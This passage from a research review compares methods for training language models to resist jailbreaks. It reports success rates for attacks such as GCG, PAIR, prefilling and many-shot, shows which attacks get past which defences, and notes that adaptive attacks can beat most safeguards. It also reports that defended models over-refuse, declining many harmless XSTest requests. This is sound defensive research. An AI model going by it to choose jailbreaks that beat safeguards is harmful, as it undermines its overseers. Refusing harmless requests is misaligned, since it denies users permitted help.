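| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |

Robustness carried over consistently to GCG and AutoDAN but unpredictably to PAIR. The perturbations were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points.

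They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. For a simplified transformer, it derives a bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and this bound shrinks as the budget for embedding attacks in training grows.

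R2D2 takes about 300 times as many passes through the network as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT. The practical difference is smaller, probably because GCG can evaluate many candidate prompts in parallel. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a Zephyr model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

### Training on changes to internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack deeper inside the model, to the activations that one layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful capabilities without removing them. An attack on the activations might bring these capabilities back out, so that training can act on them directly. For each harmful prompt, their method

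1. runs PGD on the activations at four layers, with a separate L2 budget for each, to make a harmful answer more likely,
2. updates the weights to make a refusal more likely despite those changes, and
3. limits side effects by training on harmless conversations or penalising changes in the model's predictions on them.

The attack changes the model's activations for the prompt but not for the answer. In earlier versions of latent adversarial training (LAT), the attack made the desired answer less likely without aiming for a particular harmful one. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, this untargeted training worked about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others.

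The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows refusal training that combines LAT with embedding attacks, and the middle column shows the same kind of refusal training without any attack. None of the listed attacks were used in training.

| Test | Before | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
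| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement under every attack except PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. Adding embedding and activation attacks to the training then reduced the remaining failures by half or more. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic grader sometimes mislabelled answers as harmful, so the attacks' true success rates may be lower. They still found some jailbreaks by hand. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about 1/36 as many GPU-hours.

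The released Llama 3 model refuses harmless requests more often than the 99.8% figure indicates. *MixAT* tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal. The model answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama 3.

### The methods under one set of attacks

*MixAT* also reports how often at least one of seven attack types succeeded, including direct requests. This is the counterpart of union accuracy, and it shows much weaker robustness than most of the individual results. The table is for Zephyr 7B, tested on 40 harmful requests:

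| Training | Most successful single attack | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT, penalty on changed predictions | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT, training on harmless conversations | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| *MixAT* | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
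| *MixAT* with GCG | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The LAT results may understate how well the method works. No LAT-trained version of Zephyr was available, and *MixAT* reports that the method was hard to tune. The more robust of the paper's two LAT models scored 22.9% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The success rate of the same attack against the same model can vary greatly between studies. PAIR's rate against R2D2 was 48.0% in HarmBench, 60.0% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table and 7.5% in *MixAT*. The choice of requests and the attack setup could both contribute.

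For half the training batches, *MixAT*'s method rewrites harmful requests using PAP, which generates persuasive paraphrases, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrases. For the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original requests. At least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of requests after this training, compared with 22.5% after training on paraphrases and embedding perturbations separately. Computing the attacks against the current model during training also helped. On Llama 3, preparing them all in advance on the original model raised this success rate from 25.0% to 52.5%.

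PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN never succeeded against the *MixAT* version of Zephyr, although training used none of them. But these attacks reword requests, as the training paraphrases do. GCG, which works differently, succeeded on 12.5% of requests. Adding GCG to training reduced this to 2.5%, but training took about eight times the resources and the model answered fewer harmless requests.

Over-refusal persisted in larger models. With *MixAT* training, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights resisted every attack on 92.5% of harmful requests but answered only 47.2% of the XSTest requests, down from 98.8%.

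### Newer defences

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which keeps the attacks of CAT, CAPO or *MixAT* but gives more weight to training examples with high losses. It weights each example in proportion to exp(L/(λ + κ)), where L is the example's loss, κ is a constant and λ adjusts during training. The Bayesian adversary applies the same kind of weighting to perturbations. On Mistral 7B, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate against CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%.

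The four attacks tested on one WARDEN version of Llama 3 had an average success rate of 0%, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The tests left out PAIR and TAP, the most successful attacks against CAT in the *MixAT* comparison, so the 0% average is weak evidence that the model would resist new jailbreaks.

*CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker without jailbreak templates, and trains the defended model against it. It reports that this gives broader robustness than training on fixed templates. The resulting model's needless refusals were concentrated in requests involving fiction, roleplay and games, which are also common framings for jailbreaks. If a model judges requests by their framing, it is therefore hard to make it resist these jailbreaks without also making it refuse harmless requests.

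Two other methods are designed to avoid depending on known attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using any jailbreak strategy. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the specific target from latent adversarial training and reports better robustness without excessive refusals.

Training may not always require attack prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales a small number of a model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different tokens. After training only on plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average and refused 10.3% of harmless test requests. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts to the training data hardly changed either figure (96.6% and 10.1%).

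### The *Adversarial Déjà Vu* hypothesis

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier ones. If so, training a model on those skills and enough ways of combining them might defend it against future jailbreaks without the trainer having to predict each one.

They analysed 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills in these attacks and compressed them into a sparse dictionary of basic skills, or primitives. Language models then wrote a readable description of each one. In general, a sparse dictionary approximates an item v, written as a list of numbers, by a combination of a few entries:

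$$v\approx c_1d_1+c_2d_2+\dots+c_kd_k,\qquad\text{with most of the }c_j\text{ equal to zero}$$

In an invented example, the dictionary has two primitives, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A new attack described by (2, 0, 1) is twice the first plus the second. An attack described by (2, 3, 1) includes (0, 3, 0), which no combination of the two primitives can produce, so it would contain a skill missing from the dictionary.

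Dabas and colleagues found that unseen attacks could be explained well as combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks, and that these explanations improved steadily as the set of skills grew. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), trains the model on varied combinations of these skills instead of isolated examples of past attacks. They report substantially better robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, with low rates of over-refusal. The improvement depended on covering more skills, not just on adding more training data.

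The hypothesis resembles the explanation for perceptual adversarial training, where the training set covered most of the attacks used in testing. The same hypothesis would also explain why *MixAT* generalised better to other kinds of rewording than to GCG.

Some of the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. Adding entries to a dictionary while keeping the old ones can never worsen the best fit, so some improvement with coverage is guaranteed. A better test would fix the number of primitives allowed in each explanation and compare the dictionary with one of the same size built from unrelated text. If both dictionaries explained later jailbreaks equally well, the apparent recombination would be little evidence about attacks. Published attacks may also resemble each other because researchers build on one another's work, and an attacker working independently might find something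 quite different.

If successful attacks kept appearing that a dictionary built from earlier work explains poorly, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A single new skill wouldn't refute it, because it is a claim about what jailbreaks "largely" are. If models trained with ASCoT often failed against attacks that the dictionary explains well, the hypothesis could still be true, but it would be much less useful for defence.

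The most demanding test would use adaptive attacks that look for gaps in the training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that earlier research found such attacks can get past most existing safeguards for language models.
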